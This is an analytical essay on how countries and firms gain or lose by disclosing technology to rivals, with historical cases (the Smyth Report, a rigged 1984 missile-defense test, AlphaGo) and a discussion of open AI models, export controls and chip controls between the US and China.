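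A rival is easier to reassure when it is uncertain about the threat. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Multiplying these gives a 15 percent chance of all three happening, which is enough to justify an attack. If modest measures lower the last figure to 30 percent, the total falls to 9 percent and the rival does not attack. Patell and Guest suggest several such measures, including giving Congress more control over the use of force and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave.

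Signals of restraint can also suggest to rivals that a technology is feasible. If the Pentagon suddenly adopted special rules for AI-derived weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close.

A leader could also reassure its rivals by giving up part of its lead, though Patell and Guest treat this as a separate strategy. In the earlier example, publishing enough to lower the leader's chance from 60 to 55 percent reduces its expected payoff by 10. If a war would reduce its payoff by 200, publishing is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of war by more than five percentage points. But this works only if the rival feels safer after closing part of the gap, and the rival might instead conclude that it could now win.

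### The Smyth Report and the Soviet bomb

On August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published an account of how it had built the atomic bomb. The author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, explained the physics and the main ways of producing uranium and plutonium for a bomb. He left out implosion, the technique that made the plutonium bomb work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, supported publication partly to protect its remaining secrets, because scientists and journalists were going to talk and the report would set limits on what they could disclose.

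Soviet publishers printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation of the Smyth Report in early 1946. Soviet engineers learned from it which production methods had worked on a large scale, so they could avoid some dead ends. Soviet spies had already supplied more detailed information, including a description of the implosion bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. But only a few Soviet scientists were allowed to see it, while thousands of engineers could read the report. Soviet officials could also use the report to check whether the stolen documents were genuine.

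The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown that an atomic bomb was feasible. On August 20, 1945, Stalin set up a committee to run an all-out bomb program, when Soviet scientists had barely had time to read the report.

The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviets one or two years. The report was less detailed than the stolen documents, so it probably saved them much less time. Holloway also describes a shortage of uranium as a major constraint on Soviet progress. Groves had tried to buy up the world's uranium, and if he had succeeded, Soviet scientists would have known how to build a bomb but lacked the uranium to do it.

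### A rigged missile defense test

In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, the US Army tried four times to hit a dummy warhead with an interceptor. Mahnken describes a plan to deceive the Soviet Union by blowing up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. In the early tests the interceptor missed by so much that the Army never set off the explosion. On the fourth attempt, in June 1984, an interceptor hit the target.

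Nine years later, former officials and scientists told The New York Times that the fourth test had been rigged and had misled Congress as well as Moscow. Caspar Weinberger, defense secretary at the time of the tests, would not confirm or deny approving the deception, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), then investigated. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception plan existed for the first two tests but found that it had not affected their results. It found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress by reporting the fourth test as a success. Mahnken adds that by the fourth test the Army had removed the explosive but had illuminated the target, making it easier for the interceptor's sensors to find.

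Mahnken reports that the Pentagon dropped the deception partly because the misses made it hard to present the system as reliable. Officials also worried that the Soviets would doubt America's real achievements if they discovered the bluff. Like a firm that announces products it can't deliver, the United States risked its credibility in later contests.

There is little sign that the tests changed Soviet research. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Soviet leaders saw Reagan's missile defense plans as a real threat, but he was describing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a much larger program that Reagan announced in March 1983, a month after the first test. It is also unclear whether that program achieved what its supporters claim. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, concludes from official Soviet documents that it was not decisive in advancing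 arms control. In an earlier version, Podvig (2013) went further and argued that it complicated the negotiations and did not bring the end of the Cold War closer.

Real projects have sometimes misdirected a rival more effectively. The Soviet Union developed the expensive MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile in response to American plans for fast, high-flying aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. American bombers instead flew low, where both weapons were of little use. The plans were convincing because the United States had seriously pursued them, but it couldn't have counted on misdirecting the Soviet Union when it paid for them.

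### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a system built by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in all three games. That July, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

The timing suggests that news that a technology is feasible can influence a government. Two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. But the government already had an interest in AI. It had issued a three-year plan for the AI industry in May 2016, only two months after the defeat, so officials had probably begun work on it before then. The White House had also published a national AI research strategy that October, which gave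 Beijing another reason to respond. AlphaGo may have made AI a higher priority in China without being the reason for the policy.

DeepMind had explained its method for playing Go in *Nature* in January 2016, and in March 2017 a program from the Chinese company Tencent won an international computer Go tournament. Chinese engineers could therefore reproduce much of the achievement quickly. For the Chinese government, the larger lesson was what similar research might do outside Go.

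DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company and had no reason to act on Washington's behalf. But Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American power, according to a 2025 analysis by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. A private company had in effect disclosed a capability for the United States, and the US government faced a more determined competitor while DeepMind gained the publicity.

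### Open models in the United States and China

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that open models have strategic value because they could become worldwide standards in business and research, and it wanted those models to be American. But it left the decision to release a model to the developer, and America's leading laboratories have kept their best models closed.

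China's government has encouraged open-source technology since at least 2021, when it included open source in its five-year plan. In August 2025 it called for a stronger open-source community as part of a campaign to spread AI through the economy. Chinese companies had their own reasons to release weights, as earlier sections describe. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that openness helped attract talented people. The government is therefore supporting a practice that suits it, and the releases are poor evidence of a national plan to slow American laboratories.

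They may have that effect anyway. A good free model limits what American companies can charge for theirs. It also helps Chinese firms that could not afford to train one, and gives foreign developers a reason to build on Chinese technology. But American firms can use the models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that would let it be more selective about which AI technologies leave the country. They cover 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces,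 but companies would need permission to deploy those models abroad.

China gives up little through the exemption, because a government can't recall models that people have already downloaded. The Biden administration made a similar choice in January 2025, when it restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted open ones. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025. The licensing of new releases is the more important part of China's draft. If officials approve nearly everything, companies will probably publish as before. If officials hold back the best models, China will still benefit from openness in older technology but will treat its most advanced models as a clandestine capability.

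The United States relies more on controlling chips, which limits what Chinese laboratories can do with what they read. Suppose an American publication would close half the gap, but a shortage of chips lets a Chinese laboratory use only 40 percent of what it learns. The effective s is then 0.2 instead of 0.5. In the example with W and L both at 100, publishing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 60 to 58 percent instead of to 55, and the leader loses 4 instead of 10.

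A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, Chinese laboratories could rent chips abroad that they could not import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to chips abroad.

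Chip controls offer much less protection when a company releases a finished model, because the developer has already done the training and running the model takes far fewer chips than building it. The controls therefore make it safer for the United States to allow the publication of training methods, which take many chips to use, than the release of its best weights. They also make Chinese papers more useful to American laboratories than to most Chinese ones, because the American laboratories have the chips to apply them on a large scale.

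### When the country gains and the publisher loses

A country can gain from a release that costs the publisher money. Most of the benefit goes to other firms and users, who don't pay for it. The following figures are invented:

| | A model behind the frontier | The country's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's change in profit | −15 | −40 |
| Gain to other domestic firms and users | 30 | 50 |
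| Gain to the rival state | 6 | 40 |
| National gain if the rival's gain doesn't matter (w = 0) | 15 | 10 |
| National gain if it counts fully (w = 1) | 9 | −30 |

The publisher would keep both models closed. A government that cares only about its own economy would want both released, while one that counts its rival's gains as equal losses (w = 1) would want only the older model released. If both governments set w at 1, they can't both gain from the same release, because one side's gain is the other's loss, but they can if they put less weight on each other's gains.

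The opposite conflict is also possible. The cloud company in the earlier example gains 5 by releasing its model. If the release adds 10 for everyone else in the country and 30 for a rival state, a government with w = 1 loses 15 overall and might want to stop it.

A government that wants more openness than companies would choose has to compensate them for their losses. In the table, the older model's publisher would need at least 15. A government that pays that much still gains if w is 0 or 1, because the table already counts the publisher's loss and a subsidy only moves money within the country. The US government has proposed much milder measures, mainly better access to computing power for academics and start-ups. That could help them build on open models and produce small ones of their own, but it gives a company like OpenAI or Anthropic little reason to release the models it earns most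 from.
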